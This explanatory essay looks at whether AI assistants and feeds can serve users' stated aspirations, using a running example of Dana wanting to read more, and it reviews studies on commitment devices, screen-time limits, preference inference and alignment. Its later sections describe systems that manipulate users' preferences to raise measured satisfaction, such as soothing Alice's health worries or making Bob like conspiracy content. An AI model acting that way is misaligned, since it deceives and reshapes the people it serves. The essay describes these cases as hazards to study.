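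A goal of 12 evenings a month also lets Dana put off reading for two weeks and then force herself to read on most of the remaining evenings, however tired she is. Carrera and colleagues' results favour offering the same incentive on every occasion, and making it a reward where possible. Dana could set aside $30 of her own money at the start of the month and have the assistant release $2 towards a new book after each evening of reading. These trials didn't test that arrangement, and it would work only if she didn't buy the books anyway.

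In John's trial, the bank collected the opening deposit a week after people signed. Of the 159 who signed the instalment contract, 45 never paid the deposit, so they dropped out before the contract could cost them anything. An assistant could add a similar pause by starting Dana's rule a few days after she asks for it.

The locked accounts show the danger of a contract with no end date. Of the 39 people who locked their savings until they reached a target amount, 85% made no further deposits, and their money stayed locked indefinitely. A rule that expires on a date Dana chooses would avoid this, and she could renew it if it helped.

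Both of John's contracts also let people withdraw without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a move or a natural disaster. Nobody used this exit during the six-month study, although 45% of people in the later survey reported an emergency. The penalties were small, so people may not have thought claiming worth the trouble. Still, the bank's customers did not abuse the exit, which gives an assistant some reason to offer one.

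## Are people better off when software serves their goals instead of their habits?

A commitment contract attaches a penalty to the choice a person wants to avoid. An assistant can also change the choice itself, for example by putting the novel where Dana will see it or making the video app slower to open. Researchers have tested both approaches on news feeds and phones. To judge whether people were better off, they measured how much people used an app, how they felt, or whether they approved of the result, but these measures often give conflicting results.

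### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Most feeds learn from clicks, which are plentiful and predict further clicks well. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) considers what a feed should do when users say one thing and do another. If users don't understand their own desires, the feed should follow their behaviour. If they are unhappy with their behaviour, following it reinforces what they want to change. The paper describes a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt said that Netflix's key measure, whether people watched films, could not distinguish between viewers who got value from the service and viewers who were addicted to it.

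*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes two recommenders, one built for what people want and the other for what they wish they wanted. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants rated how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to, on a 100-point scale. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's actual and ideal preferences for ten of the articles from their read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

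The main experiment had 6,488 new participants, who rated the 42 articles only on reading now and saving for later. Each was then randomly assigned to receive one recommendation from the remaining ten articles: the one the models predicted they would actually most want, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want, or one chosen at random. The software inferred people's ideal preferences partly from what they would save for later, which is a little like asking Dana on Sunday what she wants to read on Wednesday. Nobody in this experiment stated an ideal directly.

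The two recommenders sometimes picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they would have picked different ones. Scores are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Tuned to actual preferences | Tuned to ideal preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
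| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People given recommendations based on their ideal preferences rather than their actual ones clicked less and enjoyed the article less, but they thought more highly of the experience and would have paid more for it. Their recommendations were more likely to include personal finance tips and less likely to include a story about a paternity scandal.

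Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had declined it. On a real feed, people benefit only from the articles they open. We can roughly estimate that benefit by counting each point above the bottom of the scale as one unit and multiplying by the share of people who chose to read. On feeling better off, the ideal recommendation scores 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 and the actual one 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14, which is nearly equal. On time well spent, the actual recommendation scores higher, 1.49 to 1.30. Survey scales don't measure amounts, and people who skip an article may do something better with the time. Still, the estimate suggests that an assistant gains little by offering Dana a worthier book if she is less likely to open it.

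She may not have to choose between the two. On a 100-point scale, people in the training data rated the "ideal" article about 4 points lower than the "actual" one for how much they actually wanted to read it, but about 15 points higher for how much they ideally wanted to. An assistant could look for books that would rate highly on both. The gap may be different on an ordinary feed, because the researchers chose the ten articles based on how far people's actual and ideal ratings diverged.

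All the outcomes were self-reports, collected in one session and about a single article. Nobody checked whether people who read finance tips later saved more money. The questions about feeling better off and about ideals may also partly measure the same thing, since someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably think that doing so was good for her. Reading the article barely changed this opinion, which counts in the study's favour. Before reading, the ideal recommendation led by 0.69 points on how much better off people expected to be, and afterwards it led by 0.71.

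A more direct approach would let people describe the feed they want. Khambatta and colleagues suggest that users could ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, whatever their clicks imply, but their experiment did not give users this option. Ekstrand and Willemsen mention a news recommender called Buzzr, which produced more useful recommendations when it used the feeds people had subscribed to. They also describe an energy-saving recommender that ranks measures by difficulty, from turning off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests ones that match a person's ability. An assistant could similarly rank books by difficulty for Dana, using her request to decide what kind of books to suggest and her record to decide how difficult the first ones should be.

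### Limits that people set for themselves

Dana might ask for fewer videos instead of more books. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the largest experiment on requests of this kind. In spring 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

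The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Once someone reached a limit, the phone closed the app, and in most cases the person could not override this immediately. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. In surveys, the researchers encouraged people to choose limits that matched their ideal screen time, but participants were free to set none. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day on the six apps than people without it. In the final weeks, 78% of them still had limits tight enough to matter.

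In Carrera and colleagues' study, gym members often accepted commitment contracts by mistake or out of politeness. Mistakes and politeness are less likely to explain why people used the limits here, because they kept them for weeks and were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Those who used the limits also tended to report more trouble with self-control.

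The researchers also offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use during one three-week period, up to $150. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The researchers take this as evidence of habit formation, in which using an app today increases the wish to use it tomorrow. A month of help might therefore still affect Dana's evenings after it stops, but most of the effect could be gone within weeks.

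Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model to estimate how much of people's use came from self-control problems. They assumed that the limits removed these problems entirely, which would make the direct effect 22 minutes a day. But each day's extra use also strengthens the habit, so removing the problems permanently would reduce use further as the habit weakened. In the model, use eventually falls by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This estimate depends on simplifying assumptions, such as habits fading at a constant rate.

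If the estimate is roughly right, the average participant would still have spent more than two-thirds as much time on these apps without self-control problems. An assistant that treated all of Dana's video watching as temptation would probably be wrong about most of it. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their phones in general, 42% said they used them the right amount.

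Participants also predicted their own use fairly well. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. By contrast, DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym users seem to have expected to go more than twice as often as they did. One likely reason for this accuracy is that Allcott and colleagues told participants their recent average use before asking for a forecast.

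The effects on mood were much smaller than the effects on use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that the bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. People found it easier to concentrate, but they were not clearly happier, more satisfied with life, less anxious or less depressed. They also reported fewer signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep or staying on their phones longer than they intended.

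People still got what they wanted from the limits, which was to spend less time on their phones. Similarly, Dana asked to become a reader, and she may be glad to be one even if she isn't measurably happier. The small effect on mood is a reason against promising happiness and against pressing limits on people who haven't asked for them.

Most of these results probably overstate what a simple timer would achieve, because the surveys guided people through setting their limits. The participants were also volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds like Dana's had spread so widely. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a feature is merely entertaining if it makes people want to allow themselves more time with an app in future, and addictive if it makes them want to restrict that time. If Dana planned more time for videos after a week with a good series,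 that would be some evidence that she values them.

### How strict should a tool be?

People tend to ignore a limit they can easily override, but if they can't override it at all, they may get frustrated and delete the tool. Apple's Screen Time lets users dismiss a limit at once, while the blocking program Freedom can shut off a website so that users can't get round the block. Allcott and colleagues let some participants extend a limit as soon as they reached it, made others wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and gave others no way to extend it. A delay should help if people are less tempted by the prospect of using an app in 20 minutes than by using it now. The researchers left the comparison of these delays to a separate paper. But only about 4% of people with the tool used an option to turn off the limits permanently, so fairly strict limits need not drive people away when they have chosen the limits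 themselves. Payments for finishing the study may also have helped to keep them.

An app called one sec uses a much shorter pause. When a user tries to open an app she has chosen to target, one sec shows an animation, for six seconds by default, and then asks whether she wants to continue or close the app. The psychologist David Grüning led a six-week study of 280 new users. By the end, they were opening the targeted apps 57% less, according to TIME, partly because they turned back at the pause and partly because they tried to open the apps less often. A further experiment tested the pause, the option to close the app and a message encouraging reflection. The option to close had the largest effect, and the message had none. If this carries over to Dana, a button that opens her novel at nine o'clock would help her more than a reminder that she wanted to read.

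Closing an app also shuts out the content its user wants. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 YouTube users in the US and found that 48% were trying to take more control of their time on the site or planned to within a month. Only 37% of the goals people mentioned were about spending less time there. A timer can't help with another 51%, which were about watching more of some kinds of video or less of others, such as more educational videos and fewer meaningless ones.

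The researchers then gave 46 of the people who wanted to change a new app for watching YouTube videos. Each person used three versions of the app for a week each. The first opened on a page of recommendations and played the next video automatically. The second opened on a search box and hid recommendations unless the user turned them on. The third let people switch between the two designs. People rated their sessions in the app on a seven-point scale, and the table gives the median ratings.

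| | Recommendations first | Search first | Switchable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Felt satisfied | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Use supported personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes of use in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

People preferred the search-first version to the recommendations even though they spent more time on it. They started fewer videos but watched each one for longer, and several said the time felt better spent. Judged by minutes alone, searching would have seemed to make things worse. It might really have been worse for Dana, who wants her evenings for books, because better videos would still take up that time.

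Surprisingly, the switchable version succeeded even though people could leave the search page at any moment. Lukoff and colleagues think it worked because it hid temptations at the start. Participants often searched for what they had come for, watched it, and only then turned on the recommendations. An assistant could do the same by opening Dana's tablet to her page in the novel and leaving the videos one tap away.

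The evidence for the switchable version is weaker than its scores suggest. Its lead over the search-first version was statistically clear for satisfaction, but not for control or personal goals. Participants also always used it last, when they already knew the other two. The recommendations-first version was worse than YouTube in some ways, because the researchers could not personalise it and added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting. The study didn't measure whether people spent less time on the ordinary YouTube app.

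A more elaborate tool may be no better than a simple one. *A Mobile Intervention for Self-Efficacious and Goal-Directed Smartphone Use* reports a 232-person trial of an app that encouraged people to use their phones in line with their goals. App users spent less time on their phones and reported fewer problems, but they improved no more than a comparison group doing a digital detox. People with more severe problems were more likely to drop out, which makes it harder to say whether such an app helps those who need it most.

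### What happens after the first few weeks?

Khambatta and colleagues followed people for a single session, Lukoff and colleagues for three weeks, and Allcott and colleagues for 12 weeks after the treatments began. Dana may need longer than that to become a reader. People can also get used to a tool, or stop using it once the researchers stop paying them.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, note that long-term studies of tools to prevent smartphone overuse are scarce. They analysed an average of 13.4 weeks of records from 1,039 people who were already using the app one sec. Users turned back on 33% of their attempts to open a targeted app. The number of attempts fell over time, quickly at first and then more slowly.

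People also turned back on a smaller share of attempts, which could be good or bad news. Some users said they had stopped opening apps absent-mindedly, so when they did open one they had a reason. Others had got used to the pause. One wrote that waiting was now "just something that I have to do to get into Instagram". Counting openings doesn't show which explanation applies. An assistant that offered Dana a novel every night would have the same problem if she began to dismiss the offer faster. It could find out more by asking her why than by making the offer more insistent.

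About 27% of users also took at least one break from the tool of two days or more, and they were more likely to start one on a Friday than on other days. Their attempts to open the targeted apps rose in the hours before a break and were high when they returned, but soon fell again. A few days without the tool therefore did not usually undo its effect. If Dana's assistant lets her suspend her reading plan for a weekend, it could agree with her beforehand to restart it on Monday.

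These records probably make the app look more successful than it is. The researchers recruited people through a banner inside one sec, so they missed anyone who had already deleted the app. The study had no comparison group, and the app's developer, Frederik Riedel, co-wrote the paper. The logs recorded attempts to open apps, but not how long people then stayed in them or how they felt.

Even less is known about strict blocking. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a review of 32 studies, found ten in which people monitored their own use but only four that blocked or removed something.

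### When the habit is the assistant itself

Dana could also ask her AI assistant to help her rely on it less. She might have noticed that she asks it about recipes, presents and what to say to her sister, when she used to ask other people. The record of her behaviour would then consist of conversations with the assistant, and each reminder about her goal would add another. The company that runs the assistant might also earn more if she kept using it as much.

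In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services to keep participants from switching from ChatGPT to a rival. 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity.

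Those who stopped for two weeks were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. This effect is small. The typical person who stopped was less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. They also met more people in person and felt they had more social support. Their working time, mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

The participants' explanations suggest how a tool for practical tasks could affect loneliness. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, and these requests turned into conversations. But only about 8% of the written answers mentioned going to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% described improvements in their social lives, and the same proportion described little or no change. Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer,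 although the reduction did not depend on how much they used it each day.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about a request like Dana's. Its participants had not asked to cut down but had agreed to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depend on AI most. They also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, which could have influenced how they described their social lives. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group did not complete the final survey, although Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this. Of those in the two-week group who completed it, 81% had kept to the rules.

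Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had stopped for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives, neither of which was true when the experiment ended. The follow-up covered 442 of the original 625 people.

Zhao and colleagues consider AI too useful to give up altogether, so they suggest designing assistants that support contact between people. If Dana asked for a recipe, for instance, her assistant could first ask whether her sister has a good one. It could also give her a hint instead of a full answer, or suggest a day each week without it. The experiment tested only complete abstinence, so these milder measures might reduce loneliness less, but Dana would probably find them easier to keep up.

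Her assistant should also check its logs before telling her that she has cut down. At the follow-up, people in the two-week group reported much less AI use than the comparison group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was too small to distinguish from chance.

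## Can a system learn what someone wants from behaviour they disown?

Logs are a more reliable record of how much Dana uses her assistant than her own account, but it is harder to infer what she wants from them. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes someone's choices and infers a reward function, which gives each outcome a score that the person is assumed to be trying to maximise. The usual methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but in her request Dana disowns how she spent most of her last 30 evenings.

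### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions and includes her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

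Dana's 4 evenings of reading and 26 of videos therefore fit all of these descriptions:

| What Dana values | How she turns it into actions |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly what she does each evening | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | By following a fixed routine |
| The opposite of what she does each evening | By always picking the worst option |
| Reading | Well before eight o'clock, but with strong present bias later |

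Another year of evenings would not help. The proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate a description. The first three rows of the table are very simple by this measure, because a program that reproduces Dana's behaviour needs only a few more lines to generate any of them. A program for the fourth also has to specify when her self-control fails and by how much. Its mirror image, in which she values avoiding books and makes the opposite mistakes, takes a program of about the same length, so a preference for simplicity can't even establish whether Dana likes reading or hates it.

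Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible descriptions of people are always more complex than the silly ones. They argue that a realistic account of human bias needs many details, and that many attempts to find a simple one have failed. The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on this conjecture.

People still guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. A system cannot learn these from observation alone, so a developer has to build some in.

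In one well-known method, an AI helps a human who is assumed to know their own reward function. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* notes that this method gives no reason to trust what people say over what they do, or the reverse. It proposes assuming that an influence on someone's behaviour counts as a bias only if the person disowns it at some level. Dana's request would then settle which parts of her behaviour to correct for. But an AI could influence what she disowns through the questions it asks her, so the post suggests learning from data that the AI cannot affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.

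The problem can be much easier in narrow settings. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where the observer only needs to learn how someone trades off two kinds of mistake, such as treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one. The observer can recover the exact trade-off even if the person decides imperfectly. This does not contradict the general result, because the setting rules out most alternative explanations in advance. Dana's evenings are harder to interpret because nobody has a comparably short list of what Dana might want from them.

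### Assuming a model of the error

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers what people want from their choices, allowing for the errors they are likely to make. It mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict his smoking very well and still misjudge what he values. The paper's own program considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, randomness and strength of present bias, and in whether they foresee that bias. It then calculates which of them would have been most likely to make the observed choices.

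In their main example, Alice and Beth each look for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but stops at a donut shop on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Her route makes more sense if she preferred the café and did not foresee the temptation. Beth foresees it and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

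The program also analysed three trips by one walker, who ended up at the donut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. It gave a 59% chance that she prefers the café, even though she went to the donut shop more often, because the detour is hard to explain otherwise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. Opinion may have been evenly split, so this is weak support for the program's answer, but the example illustrates how one revealing choice can outweigh a larger number of ordinary ones.

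Dana would be taking such a detour if she left her tablet in the kitchen before sitting down. The assistant could learn more about what she wants from one evening like that than from several more evenings of videos. Her instruction about wine is the same kind of evidence.

But temptation is not always the best explanation for a puzzling choice. When Evans and colleagues did not say what the walker knew about the town, both the program and the human judges gave more weight to ordinary explanations, such as that she didn't know the nearer branch was open or that she liked the other one better. Similarly, Dana may not know that her library lends novels she can read on her tablet. An assistant should check for such explanations before it puts her behaviour down to weak will.

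### Six choices for next week

An assumption about someone's errors can make their behaviour useful as evidence of what they want. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between two hypotheses about Dana: she values reading but is weak-willed, or she does not value it. To update the odds, it multiplies them by how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other. If both predict that she will read on 4 evenings in 30, this ratio is 1, and her record does not change the odds.

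Now the assistant asks her on Sunday to choose a novel or videos for each of six evenings in the coming week, and she chooses the novel for five. Assume that a weak-willed reader would choose it with a probability of 0.8 each time, and someone who doesn't value reading with a probability of 0.3. The chance of exactly five novels is then:

- if she values reading: 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 = 0.393
- if she does not: 6 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7 = 0.010

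The odds that she values reading become about 38 to 1, a probability of 97%. The six choices provide evidence of this that the 30 evenings could not, but the estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions.

The figure of 0.3 matters most. Someone who doesn't value reading may still like to think of herself as a reader, and choosing a novel on Sunday requires no sacrifice. If the probability that she would choose it is 0.7, the odds are only 1.3 to 1. The calculation also treats the choices as independent. If Dana made up her mind once and filled in the week to match, her choices give little more evidence than a single choice, for which the odds are 2.7 to 1. Spreading the questions over several weeks would help make the choices more independent.

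The 30 evenings might not be neutral evidence either. If a weak-willed reader would typically manage 8 evenings in 30, Dana's 4 count against the hypothesis that she is weak-willed by about 5 to 1, and the final odds fall to about 8 to 1.

More data could improve these estimates, but it could not test the assumption that Dana's choices on Sunday reflect her values better than her choices at nine in the evening. She might instead value her videos and pick novels on Sundays out of guilt, which would predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example of a poker player who may want either to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. Watching her in other circumstances would help people tell which, but only because they already make many normative assumptions when they interpret what she does. Dana's request gives the assistant a reason to assume that her Sunday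 choices better reflect her values, but it doesn't test that assumption.

### Evidence from a feed built to hold attention

The shops in the walking example stay where they are whatever the walker does, but a video feed changes in response to what Dana does. Its operator chooses what to show her next by predicting what will keep her watching.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform operator to a party host. A guest finishes a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The paper models a user as two systems. System 1 is impulsive, and if a video appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues make the normative assumption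 that only system 2's preferences count as what the user really wants.

The model uses four quantities:

- *v*, the average value of a video to system 2 while it still wants more
- *W*, the value of what she would otherwise do, such as reading a few pages
- *q*, the chance after each video that system 2 wants another
- *p*, the chance that a video triggers system 1, which the paper calls its "moreishness"

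The average length of a session and the user's average welfare are:

- videos watched: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- welfare: (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos Dana wants and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so she wants five videos. The table shows what happens as the feed becomes more moreish.

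| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave Dana worse off on average, so system 2 never opens the app. An operator watching only session lengths would see steady success and then a sudden departure. In this example, the setting that produces the most viewing gives the user no benefit. If Dana abruptly deleted the app after months of heavy use, her tastes would not necessarily have changed.

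Longer sessions can also mean that a user is better off. If the feed had no moreishness but its videos were interesting enough to raise *q* to 0.9, Dana would again watch ten, and her log would contain the same total, but her welfare would be 10 instead of 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that there are only two reasons the most engaging content might not be the best for the user. It may be harder to stop consuming (more "moreish"), or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, engagement is a reasonable guide to welfare. An assistant trying to learn what Dana wants could therefore trust the record of recipes she cooks much more than the record of videos she finishes.

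The operator in this model cares only about users' welfare but mistakes long sessions for satisfaction. An assistant with no advertising to sell could make the same mistake if it learned from the same data.

One remedy is to ask Dana how many videos she wanted to watch. If she says about five and the log shows eight, the extra three imply that *p* is 0.75, which the assistant could not infer from session lengths alone. But the assistant should not aim only to eliminate unwanted viewing, because Dana could do that by never opening the app, even if five videos would have done her good.

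*Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, describes other ways behavioural data can mislead. For example, an algorithm would infer that people whose retirement contributions come out of future pay rises have a stronger wish to save than people who contribute from their present income. Recommenders also need many observations of an item before they can recommend it well, so they favour what is already popular and are unlikely to show Dana an obscure novel she might love.

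Some behaviour is more deliberate than the rest. Morewedge and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook in which an algorithm trained on the newsfeed posts people consumed was more biased against other social groups than one trained on their choice of friends. Similarly, the books Dana reserves at the library are probably better evidence of her values than the videos that autoplay. But Morewedge and colleagues advise against relying on self-reports alone, because people often cannot explain their intuitive choices. They recommend comparing self-reports with behaviour and running experiments. In one experiment, people who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it 22% less afterwards, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

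### What does it cost to steer a feed?

Dana could try to retrain her feed by refusing the videos she disowns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much effort this would take. A user's deliberate side decides whether to open each recommendation, and her impulsive side determines how long she stays. The algorithm has information on how different types of user respond, and it recommends whatever it predicts will keep this user longest.

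Suppose the feed can offer Dana comic clips, which she watches for 40 minutes, or talks about books, which she watches for 20. The talks are worth 10 to her and the clips 8. To make clips less profitable for the feed than talks, she must open fewer than half of the clips she is offered. She enjoys the clips, so she loses something each time she refuses one.

Her task is harder if most of the feed's other users prefer clips, since the algorithm starts by assuming that she is like them. If people with her tastes are rare enough, occasional refusals will not change its recommendations, and she must refuse every clip. In Shirali's model, that is worthwhile only if the number of recommendations she effectively looks ahead is greater than

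*r*(talk) / (*r*(talk) − *r*(clip))

where *r* is the value of each to her. With values of 10 and 8, she must look ahead more than 5 recommendations. With values of 10 and 9, she must look ahead more than 10, because she gains less from each improvement.

If she is less patient than that, opening every clip is the best strategy by her own short-sighted reckoning. The feed then shapes her viewing to suit the objective it was built for, not her goal. She would also open the same clips as someone who truly prefers them, so an assistant that imported this history could not tell the two people apart.

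Users can steer an algorithm more easily if they can send it a signal that takes a little effort. Suppose Dana can press a "not for me" button, and each press reduces her enjoyment by 1 unit. In this example, she then needs to look ahead only 3.5 recommendations instead of 5. The button lets her tell the algorithm what she wants while still watching an occasional clip. A request to an assistant could do the same with even less effort, provided the developer gives it real weight.

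The model assumes that users know how rewarding each item is for them and that the algorithm has complete information about their strategies. The first assumption is doubtful for anyone trying to acquire a new value. Callard's music student could not have said what a symphony was worth to her, so she could not have worked out how many pop songs to refuse.

### When the system can change what people want

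All of these models assume that Dana's wants stay the same while a system tries to learn or serve them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In an example much like Dana's rule about wine, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore this and order fast food. The paper then supposes that developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It could learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but in a way that might have horrified her when she made her original request.

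A standard model of sequential decisions has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, *R*_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. The system's actions can change θ, so different versions of Dana may score the same evening differently. If no course of action is best according to every version, somebody has to decide which version's scores count. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, this one would remain even if the assistant knew exactly what every version of her wanted.

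The paper compares eight possible targets and finds a flaw in each. The table applies them to Dana.

| Whose wants the assistant serves | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Dana's at each moment | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Dana's at the end | It can reshape her freely, because her earlier objections do not count |
| Dana's at the start | It can lock her into a wish she would have outgrown |
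| Those she would have had without the assistant | It cannot help her improve on where she was already heading |
| Dana's at each moment, if her wants develop as they would have without it | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Dana's right now, with no thought for later | It can still offer clickbait, and it plans poorly |
| One version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
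| Every version she could become | It may have to do nothing |

Serving a user's preferences at each moment, much as many feeds do, can reward a system for changing those preferences. In a simple example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees lowers his score by 100 points. But it also makes him like them, so each later one adds 100. By the third, his total is positive, and a system that adds up his scores would rate showing them as a success. Systems that consider only immediate reward avoid some slow forms of influence like this, but they can still favour clickbait, which scores well immediately and damages the viewer's trust only later.

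Serving the wants that someone had at the start can also be dangerous, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant got him to become one, he would hate the life. If it went on serving his original ambition, it would keep encouraging him to write while he was miserable. An assistant that treated Dana's request as permanent could do the same to her. Asking her again from time to time might not help, because if the assistant has already shaped her wants, she may just repeat them.

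Under the last target in the table, which is the paper's own proposal, the assistant may act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no assistant. If hiding the videos is worth 5 to the Dana who wants to read and −3 to the Dana who wants to watch, the rule forbids it. Opening the tablet at her page in the novel, with the videos one tap away, might be worth 2 and 0, so the rule would allow it. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many situations the rule would allow only inaction.

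Two of the other targets would stop the assistant from improving on how Dana's wants would have developed without it, even though she has asked it to help her become a different kind of person. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a person's wish about how their own wants should change. That is a serious omission for aspirational requests, which are often wishes of this kind.

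### Which influence would be acceptable?

Kanwal and Tran try to fill this gap. They think that a system that interacts with people for long enough will inevitably influence what they want, and that a rule that usually recommends inaction is of little practical use. In the approach they call Constructive Alignment, the system estimates what would be good for a person and pursues it within five limits:

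- Inner coherence: it should not cause too much conflict between the layers of her preferences, from passing wants to lasting values.
- Reflective endorsement: she should approve of the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence: it should not change her preferences too much or too quickly, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
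- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

In Dana's case, the fourth limit would rule out exaggerating the health benefits of reading, and the fifth would count against cancelling her video subscription based only on one remark.

Alice's case shows why no single limit is enough. Her assistant soothed her worries, which removed the conflict between her appetite and her values, so it would probably satisfy inner coherence. It could also pass reflective endorsement, because she was content afterwards. Dana's assistant could likewise end her conflict by persuading her that reading is overrated. The limits on influence and on false beliefs have to rule out resolving conflicts in these ways.

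Bounded influence is hard to apply to someone who has asked to change. A tight limit could block the change they want, while a loose one would permit manipulation. The baseline for measuring influence also matters, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no help at all. For Dana, the comparison could be a good librarian, who might well change her taste in books over a year but would do it openly. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when the person's current behaviour is harmful, as in addiction.

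Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the size of each limit and how to measure preference change for later work, so a developer could not yet build an assistant from their proposal. But they argue that the requirements should be stricter for systems that are persistent and personalised. Dana's assistant is both, and the longer she uses it, the harder it will be to find evidence about her that it has not influenced. It should therefore keep her original request in her own words and its record of the 30 evenings before it tried anything, although the video feed had already influenced those evenings.

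## What should an assistant do when the aspiration is doubtful or the user gives it up?

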